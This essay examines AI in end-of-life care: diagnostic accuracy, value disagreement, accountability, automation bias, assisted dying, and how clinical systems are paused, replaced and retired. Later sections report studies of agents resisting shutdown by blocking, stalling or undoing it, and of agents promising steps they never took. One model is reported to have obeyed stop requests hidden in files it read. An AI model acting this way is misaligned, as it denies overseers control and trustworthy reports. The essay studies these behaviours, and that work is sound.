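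On some medical tasks, software now makes fewer mistakes than doctors. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that works through simulated cases by asking for information and ordering tests. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

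When the system is so much more accurate than the doctor, letting the doctor overrule it could do harm. If their errors were unrelated, only the system would be right in about 53 of 100 hard cases, and only the doctor in about six. A doctor who overruled the system whenever they disagreed would then lose about nine correct diagnoses for each one gained.

Doctors who can consult the software don't necessarily perform as well as the software alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 50 physicians. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those who could consult a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who could not. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

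The Microsoft study compared the system with individual physicians, not specialist teams, and did not test whether using it would help real patients. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital. Even with these limits, it would be rash to base the case for human control on doctors being better at diagnosis.

Software can also be more consistent than experts, who often disagree about a patient's chances after cardiac arrest. A single model could give the same forecast whenever the test results are the same. It could also be quick, and relatives such as the husband might find it easier to live with an answer from software than with the feeling that they had chosen a death.

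Speed matters little in this woman's case, because guidelines tell doctors to wait, and doctors usually treat first in an emergency. Relief for the family is a better argument, but a doctor can also provide it by making a recommendation and taking responsibility for it. The husband would find little relief in an answer he thought was wrong and couldn't challenge.

### Whether skill at diagnosis carries over to values

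Microsoft's researchers could mark each answer because every case had an expected diagnosis. There is no such answer to check against when deciding whether this woman should spend another month on a ventilator for a small chance of waking with severe disability. Better medical knowledge would improve the estimate of that chance but would not show whether it is worth taking.

For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 dilemmas, each a choice between two medically reasonable options that served different values, such as respecting a patient's wishes and preventing harm. They put each case to 12 language models ten times and to 25 physicians once. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases, and its answers were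 no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians.

Suppose 1,000 patients face a choice on which doctors split 55 to 45. If each sees a different doctor, about 450 will hear the less popular recommendation. If they all consult one model that always gives the same answer, they will all hear the same recommendation, whether or not it is the one most doctors favor. Chandak and colleagues warn that a single model, deployed unchecked, would spread its own values in this way.

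The doctors' disagreement isn't ideal either, because the advice a patient hears should depend on her values and not on which doctor she sees. The models' answers changed when a case included different information about values, so telling a system what the patient cares about might help. Most models' priorities also fell within the range of the physicians', so the results don't suggest that software has alien values. They do show that a model can be very consistent on a question where reasonable people disagree.

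A model's priorities can also shift for reasons that have little to do with the patient. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), models were much more likely to choose options that served autonomy or the patient's benefit when the prompt named an individual or a medical team, rather than a committee, as the decision-maker. Some shift is defensible, since a committee may have more reason to consider fairness to other patients, but the woman's interests do not change when her doctor refers the case to an ethics committee.

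### Why a person should answer for the decision

If a doctor wrongly ends the woman's treatment, her family can demand reasons, complain to a regulator or go to court, and the doctor may lose the right to practise. Software cannot be penalised in this way. Knowing they may have to answer for the decision also gives the doctor a reason to make it carefully.

The family also needs a chance to contest the decision. The husband might dispute a fact, for example if the records describe his wife as housebound when she had only broken an ankle. Or he might accept the facts but deny that severe disability would be worse for her than death. Either way, he has to reach someone who can change the decision before the ventilator stops, because no later remedy would help his wife.

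Pope Leo XIV made a recent religious statement of this view in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), a speech on 30 October to a meeting organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life. He said that people must never delegate certain decisions, and that decisions affecting human life require "effective, informed and responsible human oversight" (English text reproduced in Marcus, 2026, *Report from the Vatican*). He also opposed legal personhood for AI, because it could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity".

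Pope Leo's examples were target lists and border databases, not hospitals. The heads of the United Nations and the Red Cross have made a similar argument in secular terms, warning that the autonomous targeting of humans by machines would cross "a moral red line" (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks*). The comparison with weapons is imperfect because a patient may have asked for her treatment to stop, and stopping it then respects her. Leo's standard for oversight carries over to medicine more easily, since a doctor who signs off a recommendation without time to read the evidence is not providing informed oversight.

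Batôt and Belli (2025), in *Algorithmic care*, reach a similar conclusion from the ethics of Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher who rejects the sanctity of human life and sees no intrinsic moral difference between killing and letting die. They welcome software that helps doctors start conversations earlier, but argue that a model can't reflect for the patient or take responsibility for the consequences. In Singer's view, a preference has moral weight because a self-aware person has reflected on it, and people are responsible for the consequences they can foresee, including those of doing nothing.

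A utilitarian could reply that accountability matters only if it leads to better results. If doctors wrongly ended treatment in 20 of 1,000 cases and software did so in five, insisting on doctors would mean 15 more wrongful deaths. This is a serious objection wherever people can count the errors. But when doctors withdraw life-sustaining treatment, the patient usually dies whether or not the decision was right, and when values conflict, people may not agree on what counts as an error. Until there is a reliable way to count these errors, a person who must answer for the decision is one of the few protections a patient has.

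### Why a human check can fail

Putting a doctor in charge protects patients only if the doctor can notice when the software is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs, makes those mistakes harder to notice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which clinicians follow bad advice despite evidence against it, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the software didn't prompt them. In end-of-life care, the first could mean stopping treatment because of a mistaken forecast, and the second could mean never discussing a patient's wishes because no alert arrived.

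*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The AI system was simulated, so radiologists' error rates may differ in practice.

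Training doesn't reliably protect doctors from bad AI advice. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those given suggestions containing deliberate, serious errors reasoned significantly worse than those given error-free ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias either, and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It adds that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to check. That is a particular worry when the AI predicts whether a patient will recover from a coma, because the only direct check is to continue treatment and wait.

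Doctors may be less suggestible in ordinary practice. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, a statistical classifier did barely better than chance at distinguishing notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show how the doctors would have handled bad advice.

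Warnings can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which contained serious errors in three of them. A comparison group saw the advice alone. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the judgments of three other models, and scored 7.6 percentage points higher. This approach suits diagnosis better than value judgments. If three models all gave a green light to ending the woman's treatment, it might only be because they share the same default values.

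Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, point out a dilemma for doctors whose software is officially only advisory. If they work out their own opinion every time, the software adds little, and if they accept its advice blindly, they are no longer a check on it. As a middle course, a doctor can record her own forecast and reasons before seeing the software's, then look hardest at the cases where they differ. Agreement wouldn't prove both right, since the doctor and the model may have learned from the same patients whose treatment stopped early. A hospital could also plant errors in practice cases and count how many its doctors catch.

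### Sharing responsibility

Many philosophers hold that people are morally responsible for an action only if they had enough control over it and enough understanding of its likely consequences. Habli and colleagues argue that clinical AI weakens both. A doctor decides whether to follow a recommendation but doesn't control how the software produces it, and often can't find out how it does so.

AI Clinician is a prototype that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Electronic records miss some of the fluid that patients lose, so the software might recommend more fluid for a patient who a doctor can see already has too much. If a tired doctor followed that advice, blaming only the doctor would overlook the people who chose the software's inputs.

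Habli and colleagues therefore want judgments of moral accountability to include developers and the safety engineers who assess how a system could cause harm. They concede that none of these people fully meets the traditional conditions for accountability either. Batôt and Belli call for traceable chains of responsibility from the design of the data to its use at the bedside, so that someone answers for every predictable outcome.

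In the woman's case, the developers might answer for counting dependence on others as a poor outcome, and the safety engineers for failing to look for foreseeable errors. Hospital managers would answer for the cut-off and for how much time doctors had to review each case. Her doctor would answer for deciding whether the forecast applied to her and for explaining it to the family. With so many people responsible, each could blame someone else, so the family should still have one named doctor who must explain the decision and can change it.

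### Assisted dying

The theologian Jones writes in *Why dying can't be left to machines alone* that no jurisdiction allows an autonomous AI system to carry out assisted dying. Jones defends a competent person's right to choose an assisted death if there are adequate safeguards, but thinks full machine autonomy crosses a moral boundary.

The best-known proposal involves Sarco, a capsule for assisted suicide. Van Kolfschooten reports in *The ‘Sarco Suicide Pod’ and Beyond* that it worked without AI when someone first used it in Switzerland, and that the authorities arrested those involved. Its developer, Philip Nitschke, is interested in using AI to confirm the user's identity and assess their state of mind. Supporters could argue that software would apply the same criteria to everyone, and that a person with capacity shouldn't need a sympathetic doctor to make a decision about her own life.

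Software could test some parts of a patient's decision-making capacity by asking her to explain her illness and the alternatives, then asking again later to see what she has retained. It is harder to tell whether she can weigh that information, because a person whose depression has convinced her that nothing will help may still answer fluently. Coercion is even harder to detect. A relative may have coached her or be listening out of view, and an identity check wouldn't reveal either.

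Suppose 1,000 people apply for an assisted death, and 50 of them lack capacity or are under pressure from someone else. Software that judged 90% of each group correctly would approve five of those 50 and turn away 95 of the other 950. Once the five had died, only the 95 could complain. Their complaints would make the software look too strict, and its developers might respond by loosening the test.

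When assessing whether someone qualifies for assisted dying, a good doctor may also discover untreated pain, loneliness or a fear of being a burden, and offer help. Jones worries that services might offer automated assisted dying disproportionately to disabled, elderly or poor people as a cheap alternative to care, and that algorithms might undervalue disabled people's quality of life. Van Kolfschooten adds that if the technology failed, it could be unclear whether the manufacturer, the healthcare provider or even the patient was responsible.

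These objections leave room for software that can raise a concern but never give approval. If someone's answers changed between interviews, it could prompt a clinician to look again. This would delay some people who are suffering and meet every requirement, so the clinician's review would have to be quick. Van Kolfschooten also suggests using AI to look for patterns in the reviews that take place after assisted deaths. That might reveal an assessor who approves almost everyone, though the finding would come too late for that assessor's earlier patients.

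### Telling a refusal of treatment from a suicidal crisis

When a patient tells a planning assistant that she doesn't want to go on, she may mean that she wants no more dialysis, or she may be having thoughts of suicide. A patient who refuses treatment turns down a particular intervention, often because of its burdens, and accepts that her illness may then cause her death. Suicidal thoughts often come with distress that could ease with help, and a seriously ill patient can have them while also refusing treatment.

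If a patient's words could mean either that she is refusing treatment or that she is having suicidal thoughts, the assistant should ask her directly which she means. If she is refusing treatment, it should record her reasons in her own words and pass them to a clinician, who can assess her capacity. An automatic crisis message could make her feel that her considered decision is being treated as a symptom. If she is having suicidal thoughts, the assistant should ask whether she is safe and immediately bring in a person, such as a nurse if she is on a ward, or a crisis line or emergency service if she is at home. If her meaning remains unclear, it should also bring in a person, and nobody should treat her words as a refusal until a clinician has spoken with her. A request for assisted dying also needs a clinician, whatever the local law.

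If an AI system responds to a patient's refusal of treatment as a crisis, she may stop speaking frankly and receive treatment she didn't want. She may also die when she could have recovered the wish to live, if the system mistakes a crisis for a refusal. Bringing in a person when in doubt is safer, and the patient keeps her right to refuse treatment.

Researchers do not yet seem to have tested whether chatbots can make this distinction. The closest evidence is *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026), which reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down each suggestion of outside help, up to ten times, and then changed the subject. Every chatbot recommended outside help, and in 99.7% of conversations it did so in its first reply.

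The chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending outside help after the user declined it. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten refusals. In all five pairs of older and newer versions, the newer one stopped sooner. When the chatbots urged the user to seek help, they asked what was preventing it in only 2% of replies.

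A chatbot can keep recommending outside help without paying attention to the person. After the change of subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies. The Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was declining help, but rarely recommended outside help again. Chatbots that stopped recommending outside help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support, which could be a particular problem for an isolated patient.

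Some of the opening messages expressed only a passive wish to be dead, which a terminally ill patient might also express. But the simulated users had no illness or medical history, and the researchers tested the models without the instructions a hospital might add. A hospital could adapt the test by giving its assistant pairs of similar remarks, one from a patient who wants to stop dialysis and one from a patient in a suicidal crisis. Clinicians would then judge whether it responded appropriately to each.

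## Switching off, replacing and retiring the system

A hospital whose planning assistant failed such a test would have to stop using it until someone fixed it. Software that is adjusting the woman's ventilator is harder to stop than a chatbot, because her ventilation must continue while somebody takes over. "Switch it off" is also ambiguous at her bedside, because it could mean stopping the software and continuing her treatment, or ending the treatment that keeps her alive.

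### Four ways to stop using a system

Clinicians override a system when they set aside its output for one patient. A pause takes the system out of use for everyone while staff investigate a problem. Replacement gives the same job to a new version or another product, and retirement ends the system's use for good. The table lists who might order each action and what they would need.

| Ending | Who should be able to order it | What has to be ready |
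|---|---|---|
| Override | Any clinician caring for the patient, at once | A quick way to record the reason |
| Pause | The senior clinician on duty | A fallback that staff have practised |
| Replacement | Managers and clinicians who have seen local tests of the new version | The old version, in case the new one fails |
| Retirement | Managers, after consulting the staff who use the system | A plan for the data, the records and current patients |

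A framework for reviewing AI research, *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*, calls for clear ways to override AI outputs without penalty. Even a small penalty could matter, because a tired doctor will probably agree more often if agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a page of explanation.

Hospitals should decide in advance what will lead them to suspend an AI tool. *High Time for Pathology AI*, which concerns software that analyses tissue samples, recommends setting thresholds for investigating a tool and for suspending it, and retesting it where needed before turning it back on. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by radiology societies, tells users to expect a model to get worse as equipment and patients change, even if the software stays the same.

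In end-of-life care, pausing the system only when its accuracy falls below a threshold would miss some of the worst failures, because self-fulfilling predictions can make a harmful model look more accurate. A hospital should therefore also consider pausing the system when treatment changes unexpectedly, for example if doctors start withdrawing ventilation two days earlier than they used to.

Retiring a system also needs planning. *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework* calls for public health agencies to plan for moving the data, recording lessons and telling the people affected. *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital "In-House" Medical Device Development and Implementation* includes decommissioning as a planned step for AI that European hospitals build themselves. If a hospital retires a care-planning assistant, patients who used it to record their wishes need to know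 where those records are now and whether they still count.

### When stopping a device ends the treatment

An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart and shocks it if the rhythm becomes dangerous. *Operational Ethics in the Cardiovascular Intensive Care Unit* notes that in a terminal illness, the shocks can be painful and bring no meaningful benefit. Turning off the shocks withdraws a treatment, just as stopping the woman's ventilator would. Both devices contain software, but neither decision is about whether the software works well.

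As with any other life-sustaining treatment, the patient may order this if she has capacity. If she doesn't, either her doctor or her surrogate decides, depending on the country. A technician or nurse changes the settings on their order.

The ethical ground for withdrawing treatment is either the patient's right to refuse it or a judgment that it no longer serves her. *Proposal and Rationale for a Cardioethics Curriculum* describes broad agreement among doctors that withdrawal is permissible when consistent with the patient's wishes. *The Role of Palliative Care in the Cardiac Intensive Care Unit* distinguishes turning off a defibrillator from euthanasia because death doesn't follow at once and the patient dies of her existing illness.

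This argument is harder to accept for pacemakers, because a patient whose heart depends on one may die soon after it stops. Doctors can usually leave a pacemaker on, since pacing rarely causes pain or prolongs dying. When a patient asks them to stop it, some hesitate. *Cardiologists' perspective on termination of pacemaker therapy*, a German survey, found that cardiologists were more willing to stop pacing in principle than in the specific cases it described. A few would refuse because they had seen patients suffer afterwards. The risk of suffering is a good reason to plan symptom relief, but patients still have the right to refuse treatment.

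Implanted devices can also come to feel like part of the patient's body, which makes turning them off emotionally harder than stopping a ventilator. European guidance advises doctors to discuss deactivation before they implant a defibrillator, and to document any later decision to turn it off. In *Deactivation of implantable cardioverter defibrillator in Japanese patients with end‐stage heart failure*, Nakazawa, Suzuki and colleagues (2020) reviewed 51 patients with defibrillators who died of worsening heart failure at a Tokyo hospital. Only 12 had the device deactivated. Some of the others may have wanted to keep it on. But because heart failure is hard to predict, a prognostic model might help by prompting doctors and patients to discuss deactivation earlier.

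Staff should be able to quickly stop software they suspect is faulty, without having to prove it first. Ending treatment needs a slower process that includes finding out what the patient wanted. Using the same procedure for both would either delay staff in stopping faulty software or let them end treatment too easily.

### Reaching a safe state

Every clinical system needs a safe state, which it can enter after a stop or failure without causing the patient avoidable harm. For a tool that only gives advice, the safe state is usually "off", and clinicians rely on their own judgment. The screen should still show that the tool is off. If a mortality alert fails silently, a doctor who sees no alerts may assume that none of her patients is at high risk.

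When software that controls ventilation stops, the ventilator has to keep running and sound an alarm, and someone who can manage it has to take over immediately. Keeping the current settings isn't always safe. If the software was gradually reducing a patient's support when it failed, the latest setting might be too low, and it could be better to return to the last one a clinician had checked.

In the University of York's *Who decides when AI is safe enough?*, Tom Lawton, an intensive care consultant in Bradford, describes trying such software himself. Every few weeks he tries an automated system that weans patients off ventilators, and the longest he has left it running is four hours. Sooner or later it does something that makes no sense to him and that it can't explain, so he turns it off.

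One doctor's experience doesn't show that the system was wrong. Weaning a patient too early or too late is risky, and nobody can be sure of the best moment, so some of the changes that puzzled him may have been good ones. But he could switch the system off because he was there and knew how to take over. A nurse looking after several patients at 3 a.m. might not be able to.

Yan Jia, a researcher at York, worked with Lawton on an alternative that only gives advice. Her software learned from patients who had come off ventilators successfully. It predicts whether a patient will be ready within the next hour and shows how much each clinical factor contributed. Doctors can also ask what would have to change to alter the prediction. They have an hour to check the recommendation, and if the software fails during that time, the ventilator carries on as before.

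Relying on clinicians' judgment works only if they still have the necessary skills. A doctor who has spent five years reading the software's forecast before forming her own may be out of practice when the software fails, and a junior colleague may never have learned to make a forecast without it. Recording their own forecasts before seeing the software's would help, as would regular sessions without the software.

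A downtime plan should name who takes over, what they will use instead, and who decides when to turn the system back on. For an alert like Penn's, doctors could go back to asking themselves whether they would be surprised if a patient died within a year. A hospital that automates ventilation needs enough staff who can manage a ventilator without the software. If it cut those posts after buying the software, it could no longer switch the software off safely.

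### New versions and old records

Suppose the software gives the woman an 8% chance of waking when it is run on Monday. The hospital installs a new version on Wednesday, and on Thursday the forecast is 3%. The update might account for the whole drop, with no change in her condition, but her family would think she had got worse. If hospital policy let doctors stop treatment when the forecast was below 5%, the update alone could have put her below that threshold.

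The simplest rule is to use the same version of the system throughout a patient's case. If the hospital has to switch, for example because the old version has a dangerous fault, staff should rerun the earlier forecasts on the new version and tell the family about any difference. *Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI* recommends using notes in the health record to tell clinicians what changed, why, and how the change affected the model's performance and calibration.

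For every forecast that reaches a decision-maker, the hospital should record the software version, the data it used, its output, who saw it and what they decided. If software adjusts a ventilator, the hospital should also record each change of settings and the time a person took over. Staff should be able to add to these logs but not alter them. Hospitals should also keep retired versions in a form they can run again, because a family may question a decision long after the hospital has stopped using the software.

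### A patient's own model after she dies

The hospital might instead keep a personalised preference predictor for too long. If developers had adapted a language model to the woman's emails and messages, it could still answer questions after her death, including questions unrelated to her medical care. Her daughter could ask it whether her mother had regretted her marriage, and the answer would be a guess even if it sounded like her mother.

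Deleting the model when the patient dies would protect her privacy, and it would have served its purpose. But her relatives might want to challenge the decision it informed. A reasonable compromise is to lock the model at that point, keep the questions, predictions and supporting evidence in her medical record, and delete the model once the time for complaints has passed. If she recovers, she should decide what happens to the model.

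When patients agree to have a model built, they should also decide what will happen to it later, including whether researchers or relatives may ever use it. If a surrogate agreed on the patient's behalf, the model should be deleted by default, because the patient never chose to leave it behind.

Deleting her personal model wouldn't remove her data from a shared model trained on many patients. Removing one person's influence from a trained model is called machine unlearning. *Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI* recommends treating this as a clinical change, which means rechecking the model's performance and returning to the previous version if it fails. But the previous version would still contain the influence the patient had asked the hospital to remove, so a hospital that promises deletion may have to stop using the model. If a company hosts the model, the hospital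 can't inspect it directly and may have to rely on the company's evidence that it has removed the data.

### Why software might resist being stopped

All these plans assume that the software will stop when someone tells it to. A model that only calculates a risk score has no way to resist. That assumption is less certain for AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and can use tools, for example to change records or schedule work.

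An agent may resist being switched off even without a survival instinct, because being switched off can prevent it from achieving its goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this incentive. In the game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human, *U*, could be positive or negative. The robot can act without asking the human, switch itself off, which has a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

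Suppose ventilator software calculates a 60% chance that reducing the woman's support would help her (*U* = 10) and a 40% chance that it would do equal harm (*U* = −10). The expected value of acting immediately is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If her doctor always judged correctly, the expected value of waiting for the doctor's decision would be 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the doctor would block a harmful change. Leaving the off switch alone therefore raises the expected value by 4.

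Doctors make mistakes, though. If the doctor blocks good changes and allows bad ones at the same rate, *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*. That is better than acting immediately only if *e* is below 40%. If the software were 95% sure that the change would help, the doctor's error rate would have to be below 5% for waiting to be better. If it were completely certain, any chance of a mistake by the doctor would be a reason to bypass her.

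Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should make AI systems suitably uncertain about what people want. They also accept that not everyone should be able to switch a system off, and give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. Their argument is less reassuring in medicine, because software that was right more often than the doctor would have an incentive to bypass her, and software already outperforms doctors on some hard diagnostic cases.

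The argument is stronger for questions of value. Software should be very uncertain whether this woman would accept life with a severe disability, and her family may know more about that. But the result also assumes the software is already trying to do what is good for people, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes getting software to do this as a difficult open problem.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad thinks that many arguments for expecting AI systems to resist shutdown leave out the effect of the request to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something it has found on a walk but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI system might favour continuing when nobody objects but stop when asked, either because the request is evidence that something is wrong or because the system gives weight to people's wishes.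 Experiments are needed to show whether real systems do this reliably.

### What the tests have found

The broadest test so far is the SurvAIval benchmark (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). It defines self-preservation as blocking, stalling or undoing a decision to shut down, replace, restrict or retrain the agent, whatever the agent's reason. In each of 142 simulated scenarios, a human tells an agent about a decision that affects it, and the agent has tools it can use to act on that decision. A language model rates the agent's behaviour, and fixed rules applied to the tool records determine whether the human got the outcome they needed.

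Across 15 models and 6,944 episodes, agents showed self-preservation 26.4% of the time. In 70% of those cases, the human did not get the outcome they needed. Rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models from the same developer could differ greatly, so a hospital can't judge a system by which company developed it.

In one scenario from Zhang and colleagues, an agent in a hospital pharmacy discovers that its own dose checks are faulty. It has to file a safety incident report, although this will lead to its permanent shutdown. They don't give a separate rate for the pharmacy, but in the group of 12 scenarios that includes it, self-preservation blocked the needed outcome in 24% of episodes. The rate fell to 12% when the agent faced restriction instead of deletion.

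In another comparison, a user asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory. The agent showed self-preservation in 10% of episodes when the memory held nothing irreplaceable, and in 54% when it also held a free clinic's only notes. Saving the notes is a reasonable aim, but the agent could have told the user about them and let the user decide. The best protection is never to let an agent hold the only copy of a patient's records.

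When the agents resisted, they mainly cited what would happen to themselves in 37% of cases, the task in 30%, and the effect on other people in 19%. These explanations don't prove what caused the behaviour, but different changes made different reasons less common. Replacing deletion with restriction reduced the cases in which agents cited their own fate, but not those in which they cited the task. Agents cited the task less often when, for example, someone else could reliably do the work. A tested downtime plan might therefore make an agent easier to stop, as well as protecting patients.

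Staff should check the device itself rather than rely on an agent's assurance that it has stopped. In 35% of the self-preservation cases, the agent promised to take the necessary step but never did. Staff should also be wary of asking a system whether to retire it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a form of shutdown avoidance in which a model argues against retiring an AI system by citing practical concerns, such as the risks of the transition. Those concerns can also be genuine, so a hospital should ask the staff who use the system.

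The 26.4% figure doesn't predict how often hospital software would resist. Zhang and colleagues designed most of the scenarios to encourage self-preservation, and the simulated human stayed silent after handing over the decision. They also counted it as delay when an agent handed the decision back, which Claude Haiku 5.5 did in 43% of its self-preservation cases. In end-of-life care, handing the decision back would often be right.

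Unclear instructions can produce behaviour that looks like self-preservation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (July 2025) describes a test in which researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems, then warned it that asking for the next one would shut it down. The model complied immediately in only 7% of runs. Compliance rose to 84% when they told it in advance to allow the shutdown, and to 100% over 1,000 runs when they also made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over the maths and explained how to comply.

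The model still complied 100% of the time when the researchers said that a newer model would replace it. The same instructions worked for two OpenAI models. The researchers concluded that their test gave little evidence of a survival drive, though they didn't rule one out or claim that the instructions would work everywhere.

A critic replied in the comments that an explicit instruction might outweigh the model's reasons for resisting without removing them, and that developers can't write one for every situation. Another research group found that clearer instructions didn't always work. Thorstad reports that in the group's tests, Grok 4 still resisted in 72% of runs when instructed to comply, and in 2% when the instruction used the strongest wording. He adds that this one model, out of 13, accounted for most of the remaining resistance. Clear instructions are therefore useful, but a hospital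 shouldn't rely on them alone.

Agents also need to know who is asking them to stop. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) interrupted seven models during coding tasks and let them check whether each request came from an authorised operator. Across three sets of tasks, between 0.8% and 3.6% of responses failed to comply. When the models could not check, the rates were mostly higher, and on one set Fable 5's rose from 0% to 23%.

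Too much compliance is also dangerous. When the researchers hid unauthorised stop requests in files the models were reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32. Ventilator software that behaved like this might stop because of a sentence in a patient's notes. But some models continued even after confirming that a stop request was genuine. A hospital therefore needs both authenticated commands and a physical control that works whatever the software does.

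### Designing a system that is indifferent to its own ending

A more ambitious idea is to build systems with no preference for their own survival. Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, expresses this goal as an equation:

U(s) − U(s′) = G(s) − G(s′)

Here, *s* is a state of the world in which the system is running, and *s*′ is the same state except that the system is off. *G* measures how well a state achieves the system's goal, and *U*, the system's utility function, measures how strongly the system favours that state. The equation must hold for every pair of *s* and *s*′, so the system can favour staying on only to the extent that staying on helps achieve its goal.

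Suppose the goal of some ventilator software is patients' recovery, which scores 80 with the software running and 75 without it. If the software favours staying on by 5, its preference equals the difference in recovery scores, as the equation requires. If it favours staying on by 8, the extra 3 is the value it places on its own continuation. If nurses would do equally well without the software, a system that placed no value on its own continuation would have no preference about being switched off.

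An indifferent system could still resist, because in this example it favours staying on by 5. Mao accepts this and suggests preventing the system from considering its own existence when it plans. He acknowledges that a capable system might reintroduce the same consideration under another name, such as "task continuity". This is a serious weakness in medicine, where patients' welfare will often seem like a good reason to keep running.

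People also can't confirm that a system is indifferent to being switched off just by reading what it writes, since training might only have taught it to hide a preference. Mao trained a small language model on 500 texts, most of them AI-generated, that expressed acceptance of ending. The model then used less language about its future and goals when describing itself, but Mao doesn't claim that it became indifferent. Current language models also have no explicit utility function to check against the equation.

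A further, moral objection is that if AI systems have experiences that matter, designing them not to care about their own survival might wrong them. Mao replies that wellbeing may not require a wish to continue existing, and that some contemplative traditions see giving up that wish as liberating. But people who meditate have usually chosen to, whereas a system would have no say in its own design. Mao leaves the question for further research.

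Another approach is to make an agent neutral about how long it runs, even when running longer would help it reach its goal. Thorstad describes an experiment by Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins in a simple grid. In one of his examples, pressing a button gives an agent three extra moves and lets it collect two coins instead of one. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, but a neutral one chooses at random between the short game and the long one. This removes a reason to resist shutdown but makes the agent less useful. Ventilator software with the same neutrality might do nothing about a failing battery.

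Rewarding agents for moving towards shutdown could also go wrong. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that an agent might stay on to keep earning rewards for preparing to stop. More generally, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five classic requirements for accepting correction in every situation of the kind it studies. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes stable indifference to correction as unsolved.

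Ventilator software should run reliably until an authorised person stops it, then hand over without harming the patient. Indifference to being shut down doesn't quite meet that need. *Corrigibility Transformation* cites work by Carey and Everitt that makes harmless shutdown a requirement in its own right. An agent that stopped instantly whenever asked could still fail that requirement if stopping abruptly caused harm.

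### Whether a model's stance on its own ending could affect its advice

A language model that argues against its own shutdown might also be too quick to recommend keeping a patient alive. Training it to accept shutdown calmly could instead make it too quick to recommend stopping treatment or to describe death as peaceful. Mao's proposal makes the second possibility easier to imagine because he based his idea of indifference on descriptions of the suicidal state of mind, though he does not endorse suicide. A model trained on such descriptions would need very careful testing before it talked to a dying patient.

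No published study seems to have tested whether a model's stance on its own ending affects its end-of-life medical advice. The nearest evidence is indirect and comes from an experiment by Chua and colleagues, described in *When AI Says It Feels* (2026). They trained models to claim that they were conscious. The models then expressed sadness about being shut down, although the training texts never mentioned this, but they remained helpful on practical tasks. The experiment shows that training on one topic can change what a model says about another, but not whether the change would reach medical advice.

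Studies of medical advice haven't examined the link either. Neither Chandak and colleagues nor *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* varied the models' attitude to shutdown. There is currently no good reason to assume the effect exists or to rule it out.

Researchers could test directly whether a model's attitude to its own shutdown affects its advice about stopping treatment. They could train one copy of a model to accept shutdown and another to value its own survival, leave a third unchanged, and ask all three to advise on the same patients. One of Chandak and colleagues' cases, about a newborn who might survive intensive care with severe impairment, would suit this test well. If the copy trained to accept shutdown recommended stopping treatment more often than the unchanged copy, and the copy trained to value survival did so less often, that would be evidence of an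 effect.

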